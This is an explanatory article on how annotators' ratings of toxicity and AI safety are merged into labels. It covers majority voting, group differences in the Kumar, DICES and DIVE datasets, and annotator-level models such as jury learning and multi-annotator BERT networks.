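# Jury learning and annotator-level models: keeping minority judgments in the labels that train and check AI

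## How many ratings become one label, and who is outvoted

Data annotation means attaching human judgments to material such as social media posts, photographs or a chatbot's answers, so that a computer model can learn from them or be tested against them. Annotators mostly agree about a photograph of a cat, but they differ a great deal about toxicity, hate speech and harm, and the usual practice is to keep the most common answer and drop the rest. Annotator-level models are machine-learning methods that keep the other answers too and predict how each annotator would judge a new text. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of that name, which takes its decision from a panel of these simulated annotators and requires someone to state openly who is on the panel.

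Usually, a developer pays several annotators (often called raters) to judge each item and uses a rule to merge their answers into one. The developer trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to reproduce these merged answers, then scores it against other merged answers. Dissenting judgments are therefore missing from both the training data and the test data.

Suppose five people rate a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, where 2 or more counts as toxic, and they answer 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4. The majority label, the single answer left after a vote or an average, is "not toxic". A comment that all five found harmless would get the same label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes how annotation teams then treat this result as a "silver label", a stand-in for a truth that nobody has established.

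A soft label records how the raters split, such as 60% not toxic and 40% toxic, but not who gave each rating. Two comments can have the same 40% even if the two raters who chose "toxic" were the only women on the panel for one comment and had nothing in common for the other. An annotator-level model starts from the full record, in which each rating stays attached to the person who gave it, and learns a separate pattern of judgment for each person. Its outputs are still predictions, and they cover only the people in the dataset.

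Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on all five ratings without merging them can still get the majority's view, because a classifier with one output per comment makes the smallest error by fitting the largest group. In the example, the whole number with the smallest total distance from 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4 is 0.

Many checks on AI systems rely on the same procedure. An oversight signal is any human-derived judgment that a developer uses to train, filter or evaluate an AI system, such as a safety label on a chatbot's answer or a score that steers a model during training. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that disputes over safety labels typically end in a majority vote, which may silence minority perspectives. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its moderation classifier, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content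 Detection in the Real World*, had already conceded much the same.

### What five ratings do to a small group

Suppose that 10% of the available annotators belong to the target group, the people a given text demeans or attacks, and that a platform draws five annotators at random for each comment. The chance that all five come from outside the group is $0.9^5$, or 59%. The panel includes exactly one member for 33% of comments and two for 7%. Members form a majority, three or more of the five, for 0.86%. So when a panel includes at least one member, members are the majority about one time in fifty.

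Hiring more annotators improves the soft label but does not help the group win the vote. With fifty annotators per comment, only 0.5% of comments would have no annotator from the group, but the chance that its members form a majority would fall to almost zero.

None of this hurts the group if its members judge as everyone else does, or if enough outsiders share their view. But *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) gives evidence that majority votes do override many annotators. It compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels for the same items, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa under 0.3 with the majority label for "disgust". In a sentiment dataset, the share was also about a third, or more than 450 people. Some of them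 may have been poor annotators, since a low kappa can result from carelessness as well as consistent disagreement.

### The Kumar dataset

Several later systems learn from the same collection of ratings. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) gathered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and had five people rate each one from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The 17,280 annotators all lived in the United States and came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They also reported their gender, age, race, sexual orientation, religion, politics, education, whether they were parents, and whether they had ever been the target of toxic content. The data is so useful because it combines individual ratings with personal attributes at this size.

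The team chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. For 78% of the comments, five ratings were enough to bring the running average within 10% of the ten-person average. This is a sensible way to decide how many ratings an average needs, but it doesn't test whether five people represent anyone in particular, because a view that is rare among ten annotators barely moves their average.

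The dilution example also applies to the pool's real shares, where about 16% of annotators identified as LGBTQ+. If panels of five were formed at random, 42% would have no LGBTQ+ member and about 3% would have an LGBTQ+ majority. For the 1% of annotators who identified as non-binary, 95% of panels would have no non-binary member, and roughly one in 100,000 would have a non-binary majority. Each panel rated the same twenty comments, so a group missing from one comment was also missing from nineteen others.

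Kumar and colleagues considered two ways to merge the five ratings. Taking the highest gave a fairly even spread of scores, but they found that it often reflected a single outlier, so they took the median, the middle rating. When they needed a yes-or-no answer, they called a comment toxic if its median was 2 or more. This is a majority vote, because the median reaches 2 only when at least three of the five people rated the comment 2 or more. An outlier who raises the maximum could be a person having a bad day or the only member of the target group on the panel, and neither rule distinguishes between the two.

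Only 15% of the comments received five identical ratings. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", only 28% did. These figures overstate how much people disagree about ordinary posts, because the team deliberately chose contested comments. It scored candidates with Perspective, Google Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, ran a pilot to find the score ranges where raters agreed least, and took extra comments from those ranges. One fifth of the dataset has scores between 0.7 and 0.8, where pilot agreement was 65%.

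Models of individual annotators have little data from which to learn each person's judgment. In a sample of 5,002 of these annotators, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, counted between 20 and 120 ratings per person, with a mean of about 22. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports another complication for such models, which is that a few comments have far more than five ratings, very likely because of a data error.

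### Slips, unclear texts and settled opinions

An annotator who disagrees with the others may hold a minority view, or may have hurried, misclicked or rated the wrong thing. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of safety datasets that show a user's request together with the AI's reply. Annotators told to judge only the reply may still mark the pair unsafe because the request was unsafe.

Other disagreements arise because a rule is vague or a text lacks context. A rule against "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the annotator cannot see that.

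Some annotators understand both the instructions and the text, would give the same answer next week, and still disagree with others about what counts as harm. Better supervision fixes carelessness and better wording fixes confusion, but with this kind of disagreement someone has to decide whose view should count. A majority vote treats all three alike. Harvey and colleagues use finer categories (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) and also conclude that problems that look identical in the finished labels need different fixes. The categories overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous policy requires someone to choose between values. Oesterling and colleagues concede that apparent ambiguity may turn out to be a conflict of values.

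Evidence suggests that some disagreement between annotators reflects stable differences in judgment. In HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 split the annotators purely between "hate speech" and "offensive". Random clicking would not concentrate disagreement on one pair of labels in this way, but the annotators could have differed either in their values or in how they read two poorly distinguished labels. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) adds that comments with low agreement still help to train a detector of offensive language, which random labels would not do. Some disagreement is noise, though. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021), annotators who labelled the same tweets twice agreed with themselves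 more than with one another, but far from perfectly.

### The Disagreement Deconvolution

Those repeat ratings offer a way to measure the noise. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they rated the same item again and again with no memory of earlier answers. Anything else is a slip. If an annotator slips with probability $p$, two ratings of the same item by the same person conflict when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

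$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Few datasets contain enough repeat ratings to do this for every person and item, so the method pools items on which the crowd split in similar proportions. The paper's example is a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, from a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments with more than 100,000 repeat ratings. On comments with that kind of split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts $p$ at about 0.18. After the correction, 54% of the ratings count as settled "toxic" judgments and 28% as settled "not toxic" ones, and the method sets aside the remaining 18%. Removing noise always favours the larger side, and here it turns a three-to-two split into nearly two to one. The final step scores a classifier against individuals' settled opinions instead of one merged label.

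The usual score for toxicity classifiers is ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The paper's headline result is a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but these scores are for different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published score on the Jigsaw task. The 0.73 (0.734 before rounding) is for a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority's answer. That classifier scores 1.0 on merged labels, so 0.734 is the limit for any system that has to answer yes or no. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who object could get a higher ROC AUC. When the same real classifier was used for both scores, the fall was from 0.973 to 0.726.

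Removing the noise raised the imaginary classifier's score from 0.697, measured against the raw individual ratings with their slips included, to 0.734. Most of the gap below 1.0 remained, and on this estimate it comes from lasting disagreement between people. A second method, which estimates noise from how well similar annotators predict each other, gives 0.806, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Gordon and colleagues advise using repeat ratings wherever they exist. After the same treatment, accuracy was 91.1% on a set of everyday images and 99.7% on picking the right sense of an ambiguous word.

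Another figure from the same experiment answers the question of who loses the vote more directly. The imaginary classifier's recall was 0.494. Recall here is the share of individual "toxic" judgments that fall on comments the classifier flags. Even a flawless copy of the majority would thus miss about half of the occasions on which a person found a comment toxic and, on this estimate, would stand by it. (The second noise estimate puts the recall at 0.623.)

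Repeat ratings can reveal inconsistent answers, but not a misreading of the instructions that someone repeats every time. That person's primary label is stable, so the deconvolution treats the mistake as an opinion. The method also gives each annotator one vote, which, as its inventors acknowledge, still puts small groups at a disadvantage.

### Should annotators give their own opinion?

Whether consistent dissent should be kept in the data depends on what the developer asked annotators to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, the developer encourages annotators to use their own judgment and treats the dataset as a survey of their beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes one belief into guidelines and asks every annotator to apply it, even if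 they disagree.

They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

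The case for the prescriptive approach is strong. Users of a social media platform can fairly expect the company to apply its content policy equally to all of them, and an AI developer with a written safety policy is in the same position. Under such a policy, a rating that departs from the guideline is an error, and averaging it away is unfair to nobody. Disagreement becomes useful for maintenance, because it shows that an annotator misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. The guideline also states the belief that the data encodes, so outsiders can read and criticize it, which they cannot do with the accidental mix of opinions in an ordinary crowd.

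One reply is that the choice between beliefs has only moved from the annotators' vote to whoever writes the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues themselves warn that the drafting can disregard non-majority views if marginalised people have no part in it. High agreement does not answer this objection, because it shows only that twenty people can follow a document. As Harvey and colleagues stress, annotators can agree while all applying the same flawed assumption. Annotators also fall back on their own judgment where the guidelines don't cover a case. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, in which annotators record which guideline they applied to each item so that a later reader can trace a disputed label to a rule.

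The other reply is that the conditions rarely hold. The third group in the experiment had a definition, and its members disagreed as much as people who were giving their personal opinions. If a dataset's annotators had only a definition to follow, we cannot say that the dissenters broke a rule. Oesterling and colleagues observe that two popular collections of AI safety labels, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, provide bare safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed guidelines. The Kumar survey set no written standard and, as Orlikowski and colleagues note, encouraged annotators to judge for themselves. A dissenting rating in it may be careless but cannot be a breach of policy, and taking the median discards part of what the survey was meant to collect.

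## Do affected groups rate harm differently?

Several research teams have asked people from different groups to rate the same comments, chatbot conversations or images, to test whether small groups judge harm differently from everyone else. They usually find differences, but the average gaps are mostly small and depend on the group, the question and the material.

### Three pools of raters and 25,500 comments

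*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of raters in the United States: one of people who identified as African American, one of people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. The control pool differs slightly from the crowd a developer would normally hire, which would include some people from both groups.

The comments came from Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments on news articles. The team drew 8,500 that mention African Americans, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mention neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for a total of 15 ratings per comment and 127,500 per pool. The team says there were hundreds of raters. The raters scored toxicity on a four-step scale ("very toxic", "toxic", "unsure", "not toxic") and answered separate questions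 about insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, which are negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity.

Recruitment probably made the pools more alike than the communities they came from. A contractor recruited only English speakers aged 18 to 35, gave them 50 test questions about toxicity, and picked the highest scorers from those who got at least 75% right. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still favoured people who shared the researchers' general idea of what toxic means.

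To compare the pools, Goyal and colleagues used ordinal logistic regression, a method for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing. Let $Y$ be a toxicity rating, coded from −2 for "very toxic" to 1 for "not toxic". For any cut-off $k$ on this scale, the model compares the odds that a rating falls on the harsher side:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(Y \le k \mid \text{control}) \,/\, P(Y > k \mid \text{control})}{P(Y \le k \mid \text{group}) \,/\, P(Y > k \mid \text{group})}$$

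The model assumes this ratio is the same at every cut-off. A ratio below 1 means the control pool was less likely than the group to apply the label. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Question | Control against LGBTQ pool | Control against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 (0.939–0.976) | 0.986 (0.968–1.004) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 (0.886–0.925) | 0.942 (0.923–0.962) |
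| Insult | 0.930 (0.912–0.948) | 1.066 (1.046–1.086) |
| Profanity | 0.957 (0.932–0.982) | 0.954 (0.930–0.978) |
| Threat | 0.820 (0.784–0.858) | 0.714 (0.684–0.745) |

The LGBTQ pool was more likely than the control pool to apply each of the five labels. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, and it was less likely to call a comment an insult.

Most of these effects are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool had called comments toxic in 20% of its ratings, a ratio of 0.957 would put the control pool at 19.3%. The ratio furthest from 1 is for threats, which raters rarely see in news comments. If the African American pool had seen a threat in 1% of its ratings, the control pool would have seen one in about 0.7%.

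The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because ratings by the same person resemble one another, and so do ratings of the same comment. The team entered comment and rater numbers into the model, but its overall test has only three degrees of freedom, so the model apparently did not estimate a separate effect for each comment or rater. A ratio as close to 1 as 0.957 might not be statistically significant under a stricter test.

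### Disagreements that cancel out

The average difference between the pools over 25,500 comments is close to zero partly because each pool is harsher on different comments. The average toxicity scores of the African American and control pools differed by at least one full step on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools did so on 12.5%. The differences went in both directions about equally often. Some of them are due to chance, since two panels of five raters from the same pool would also sometimes differ this much, but the paper doesn't report how often.

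The comments with the widest gaps suggest why the direction varies. Goyal and colleagues quote one that complained that a news story had left out the race of a black killer and his white victims. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the five control raters did. The ratings were reversed for a comment that sarcastically suggested people would call a gunman mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. Similarly, all the LGBTQ raters objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, which no control rater found toxic. But they accepted a sarcastic attack on Christians who reject gay neighbours, which four of five control raters found toxic.

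These are extreme cases that the team picked from the top of a ranking, but they fit a broader pattern. Among the comments on which the pools' average scores were at least a step apart, the control pool's average was on the toxic side for 7.2%, against 4.5% for the African American pool. In the LGBTQ comparison, the shares were 6.6% for the control pool and 5.3% for the LGBTQ pool. Affected groups are therefore not simply more sensitive. When outsiders vote, they can miss an insult that members recognize, and they can also flag members' own irony or anger about prejudice as toxic.

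Orlikowski and colleagues cite the study for the finding that LGBTQ people tend to find content attacking their own group more toxic. The study's examples support this, but its odds ratios do not test it, because the paper gives one ratio for each question and pool and none specifically for comments about the group. Identity mentions offer some indirect evidence. They appear in 71% of the comments on which the pools' average scores were a step or more apart, and in about 49% of those with identical averages. But the study's team had picked two thirds of all the comments because they mention one of the two groups, so 71% is close to what chance would produce. The 49% is the unusual figure, perhaps because many of the comments with identical averages are plainly harmless.

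Classifiers trained on the three pools' ratings also performed differently. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the ROC AUC was 0.792 for the classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings, 0.746 for the control classifier and 0.709 for the one trained on African American ratings. On test comments from Civil Comments, the LGBTQ classifier scored lowest at 0.869, followed by the control at 0.903 and the African American classifier at 0.914. Neither test set's labels came from specially recruited groups, so a high score doesn't mean that a classifier agrees with the people it was meant to represent.

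Another test checked whether a classifier gives harmless comments that contain an identity word lower toxicity scores than toxic comments without one. The classifier trained on ratings from African Americans did better than the control classifier for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer", so one minority's ratings did not reliably improve results for comments that mention another.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

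Five ratings per pool are too few to show how opinions vary within a group on any one item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. Raters judged a chatbot's last answer in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. In the part called DICES-350, each of 123 people in the United States rated all 350 conversations. The team removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In DICES-990, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations between them, with 60 to 70 ratings on each.

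The 104 raters left in DICES-350 included 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Each answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

A large and varied panel does not make a majority vote more protective. In-house safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, while the reverse was true on only 4%. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so their labels reflect a policy rather than the truth about harm. But the vote evidently discarded many "unsafe" ratings, since a third of all ratings were "unsafe".

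In a conversation discussed in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the others were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% chose "unsafe", compared with 36% of White raters. The gap between women (61%) and men (55%) was much smaller. In the oldest age group, 67% chose "unsafe", compared with 55% in the youngest.

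Majority voting can turn such a gap into opposite labels. If a developer drew five raters at random from a population that chose "unsafe" at the White raters' rate, three or more would choose it 25% of the time. At the Black raters' rate, the figure would be 84%. The conversation would usually enter the dataset as safe if White raters labelled it and as unsafe if Black raters did, even though more than a third of White raters found it unsafe.

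### Separating the group from the person

One conversation cannot establish a general difference, and simply pooling all the ratings would exaggerate the evidence. Someone who is strict about everything contributes 350 strict ratings to DICES-350, and an ordinary regression would count these as 350 separate pieces of evidence about her group. Homan and colleagues therefore used Bayesian multilevel models, which allow for the fact that many ratings share a rater or a conversation. In simplified form, such a model is

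$$Q_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_1 X_{1i} + \dots + \beta_k X_{ki} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives conversation $j$ (0 for safe, 1 for unsure, 2 for unsafe). Each $X$ is 1 if the person belongs to a particular group and 0 otherwise, and its $\beta$ is the effect of belonging. The term $u_i$ absorbs the person's general strictness, $v_j$ absorbs how unsafe the conversation seems to everyone, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. Further terms can cover combinations of attributes. Being a South Asian woman can then have an effect that differs from the sum of the effects of being South Asian and being a woman. Researchers call effects of this kind intersectional.

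The team compared seven versions of the model on both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. They found strong combined effects of race or ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. The experts had separately judged how harmful the conversations were. Raters of every race and ethnicity responded to that level of harm, but Indigenous and South Asian raters responded most. Education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters.

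These findings are a good reason not to sort raters by one attribute at a time, but some of them rest on very few people. The data includes ten Indigenous raters, so splitting them by education compares a handful of individuals. Much of the panel lived in India, so an effect of being South Asian may partly be an effect of living there. Forty-four raters did not report their race or ethnicity.

Aroyo and colleagues caution that not all demographic attributes matter equally for safety ratings. In DICES-350, even which group agrees most within itself depends on the measure. Latine raters have the highest inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, while White raters have the largest share of people who chose the most popular answer.

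### Images and thirty combinations of attributes

Google researchers later applied the same approach to image generators. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 pairs of a written prompt and the image it produced. They recruited raters to fill 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Their main analysis covers 31,980 responses from 637 raters, with 20 to 30 of the groups represented on every image. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

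The team expressed each gap as the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, so 0.5 means no difference. When raters judged harm to themselves, the probability was 0.55 for women against men, 0.57 for Black against White raters and 0.503 for the youngest against the oldest. All three differences are statistically significant, but with this many ratings even a gap of 0.003 is, so significance doesn't mean a gap is large. When raters judged harm to other people, the probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. A developer who asks raters what "people" would find harmful may therefore learn less about the groups' own views.

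DIVE also measures whether each group has a shared view, using an index from *GRASP* (2023), a framework for finding systematic disagreement between groups of raters. The index divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders. A value of 1 means that members agree with one another only as much as they agree with outsiders. *GRASP* pairs the index with a permutation test, which shuffles raters between groups to estimate how large a value chance alone would produce.

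The index was 1.12 for Black raters overall, almost 1.4 for those in the youngest age group and about 1.3 for those in the middle one. Only these values stayed significant after a correction for testing many groups at once. The index was only 1.04 for women and for the youngest group as a whole, so broad categories mixed people who had little in common on this task. No group defined by gender and age alone had a significant value.

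To see how this would affect the final labels, the team simulated ordinary safety evaluations. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and repeated the draw 100 times. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each reliably flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that the rest of the raters passed as safe. The category has 450 images, so changing the panel would reverse about 5% or 6% of its labels. White panels missed 17 images that the others flagged. These numbers would probably be lower for everyday images, because the team deliberately chose disputed ones.

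Rastogi and colleagues also report that raters trained in safety policy missed many "bias" images that the varied panel found harmful. This is partly because of how the team chose the images. In the source dataset, one person had submitted each image as unsafe and five policy raters had then judged it. The team gave first priority to images with three "unsafe" votes out of six, counting the submitter's. Only two of the five policy raters had voted "unsafe" on these images, so the policy majority was always "safe". The team also did not know the policy raters' demographics, and acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of training from that of background.

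Newer datasets extend this work beyond American raters. *GENDIS* (2026) contains 3,200 YouTube comments about gender from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. It keeps every annotator's label so that researchers can analyse disagreement, but its final label for a comment's stance on gender still requires at least two annotators to agree.

### Beliefs, experience and gender

Group membership may matter because it goes along with something else, such as beliefs. Two online studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured annotators' beliefs directly. Annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Homan and colleagues, describing these studies, report that 641 people rated 15 posts in one, while in the other 173 people rated about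 600 posts, with six raters per post. They add that demographic attributes were linked to ratings of anti-Black posts, but less so to ratings of African American English or vulgar posts.

If beliefs drive the ratings, the average for White annotators depends on which White annotators a recruiter hires. The finding also complicates the case for preserving dissent, because some of the people who consistently rate anti-Black posts as not toxic hold racist beliefs, and a dataset that preserves every consistent judgment will include theirs.

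Homan and colleagues summarize an analysis of the Kumar dataset in which LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic, but people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to. The latter may have become used to it, or may have compared each post with worse ones.

Results for gender are the least consistent of any attribute. Women gave higher harm scores than men in DIVE, but Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for gender differences in four language datasets and mostly found none. They compared the answers of men and women, then shuffled the annotators between the two groups up to 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a larger gap. The exception was a sentiment dataset,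 in which men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. Neither women nor men agreed significantly more with their own gender than with the other in any of the four datasets.

This null result is weak evidence about harm, because the tasks were labeling emotion in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and whether a writer believes a statement. Biester and colleagues warn against generalizing it to other tasks. The headline data is even weaker evidence, since it came from three men and three women. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could hardly separate a gender difference from the habits of those six. Still, the study is some evidence against assuming that every demographic attribute affects every kind of label.

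### Small gaps between groups, wide disagreement inside them

All these differences are between averages, and an average can move while most individuals overlap. Statisticians split the total variation in ratings $Y$ into the variation inside groups $G$ and the variation between the groups' averages:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid G)]}_{\text{inside groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid G])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

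In the lynching example, 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters chose "unsafe". The difference between the two groups' averages accounts for about 11% of the variation among these 48 people, and disagreement within each group accounts for the other 89%, even though the conversation was chosen to illustrate a racial gap. DIVE's probability of 0.57, averaged over many images, corresponds to a much smaller difference between groups. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the averages would be a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and group membership would explain about 1.5% of the variation among Black and White raters.

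Even in groups with a shared view, raters may agree only weakly with one another. Agreement among all DIVE raters was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If young Black raters agreed with outsiders at that level, an index of 1.4 would put their agreement with one another at about 0.34, which is still low.

More raters would not remove this disagreement. A larger sample estimates each group's average more precisely, so even very small gaps between groups become statistically significant, but the spread of opinion within each group stays the same. Inferring one person's judgment from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and Orlikowski and colleagues warn of it in research on annotators. In the lynching example, a model that predicted "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be wrong about 16 of the 48 raters. Whether a group's average improves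 predictions about its members at all is a separate question.

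## One output per annotator: the multi-annotator network of Davani and colleagues

A model can learn a person's opinions from that person's own ratings instead of guessing them from the group's average. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built text classifiers that do this, with a separate output for every annotator. The method needs an anonymous annotator number on each label but no demographic information.

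Besides wanting to preserve minority views, the team had a technical reason to distrust majority labels. Suppose two posts contain the same phrase, and most annotators of the first post find it offensive while most annotators of the second do not. The posts get opposite labels even if every annotator is consistent, and a classifier trained on majority labels has to fit both.

### A mostly empty matrix

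The annotation matrix has a row for each item and a column for each annotator. The entry $y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ called item $i$ hateful, 0 if not, and blank if they never rated it. Majority voting reduces each row to one label, whereas a multi-annotator model learns a pattern from each column.

The main test used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Its 18 annotators gave 86,529 labels, an average of 3.13 per post. If every annotator had labeled every post, there would be 497,970 labels, so about 83% are missing. About 96% are missing in GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts with emotion labels from 82 annotators, and more than 99.9% in the Kumar dataset.

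The number of labels in each column matters more for learning than the share of blanks. The Gab annotators labelled 4,807 posts each on average, though some labelled far more than others.

### Three designs

All the classifiers start from BERT, a language model that converts each post into a list of 768 numbers. They differ in how much of the network the annotators share:

- The ensemble shares nothing. It has a complete copy of BERT for each annotator, and each copy learns only from the posts that its annotator labelled.
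- The multi-label design has one BERT and one final layer, which produces a yes-or-no answer for every annotator at once.
- The multi-task design also has one BERT, but gives each annotator a separate final layer, called a head.

The two shared designs have to cope with the blanks during training. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such models, write the quantity to minimize as

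$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, p_j(x_i)\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled item $i$ and $p_j(x_i)$ is the predicted answer of annotator $j$. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the model gives less probability to the label that the person chose. Blank entries add nothing to the sum. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, training adjusts their three heads and the shared BERT, and leaves the other fifteen heads alone. Each annotator's predictions still benefit from posts that the annotator never saw, because those posts improve the shared part.

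For yes-or-no labels, a multi-task head that consists of one linear layer and chooses between two answers can represent the same patterns as a single yes-or-no output in the multi-label design. Any difference between the two designs' scores therefore probably comes from differences in training.

To get one decision, the program predicts an answer for every annotator and takes a majority vote:

$$\hat{y}_i = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j=1}^{|A|} \hat{y}_{ij} > \frac{1}{2}$$

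where $|A|$ is the total number of annotators. A developer can change this last step without retraining anything, and jury learning replaces it with a panel that someone chooses.

### Hate speech results

The baseline was a single BERT classifier trained on majority labels. The table gives results on the Gab corpus in percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful according to the reference labels, recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, and the F1 score combines the two.

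| Model | Precision (majority labels) | Recall (majority labels) | F1 (majority labels) | F1 (individual labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | not given |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 60.7 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 63.2 |

The multi-task network predicted the majority's answer slightly better than the classifier trained only on majority answers. The ensemble did worst, probably because each copy of BERT learned only from the posts one annotator had labeled. It also took about seven times as long to train as the multi-task network.

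The gain in F1 came with a loss of recall. The baseline and the multi-task network classified 1,945 posts differently. In 58% of these, the baseline wrongly flagged the post as hateful, often over a slur or the name of a social group. But in another 22%, the multi-task network missed a hateful post that the baseline caught, and the reverse happened in under 8%. A platform that mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might prefer the baseline, at least before anyone adjusts either system's threshold.

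The individual-label column compares each prediction with the same annotator's label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that these scores are not comparable with the baseline's 57.3 because that score is for a different task. They don't report how well the baseline's single answer would match individual annotators' labels, so the table cannot show that separate heads predict those labels better than the majority's answer does.

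No model could reach 100 in that column. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Under the slip formula from the Disagreement Deconvolution, this means about 15% of ratings are slips, so even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's settled opinions would match only about 85% of the labels.

### Eighteen predicted votes against three real ones

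The model's decision is a majority vote over its predictions for all 18 annotators, while the reference label is the majority vote of the three or so who rated the post. Davani and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model has no information at prediction time about which annotators those were.

Suppose that 7 of the 18 annotators would call a post hateful. A perfect model of all 18 would predict the majority label, "not hateful". But if only three of them, chosen at random, had rated the post, there is a 33% chance that at least two would have called it hateful. The reference label would then be "hateful", and the test would mark the perfect model wrong. This split is realistic, since 7 of the 18 heads chose "hateful" for several of the posts that the paper prints.

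The majority-label scores therefore depend partly on which annotators happened to rate each post. The individual-label scores avoid this problem, so they better measure whether a model has learned what particular people think.

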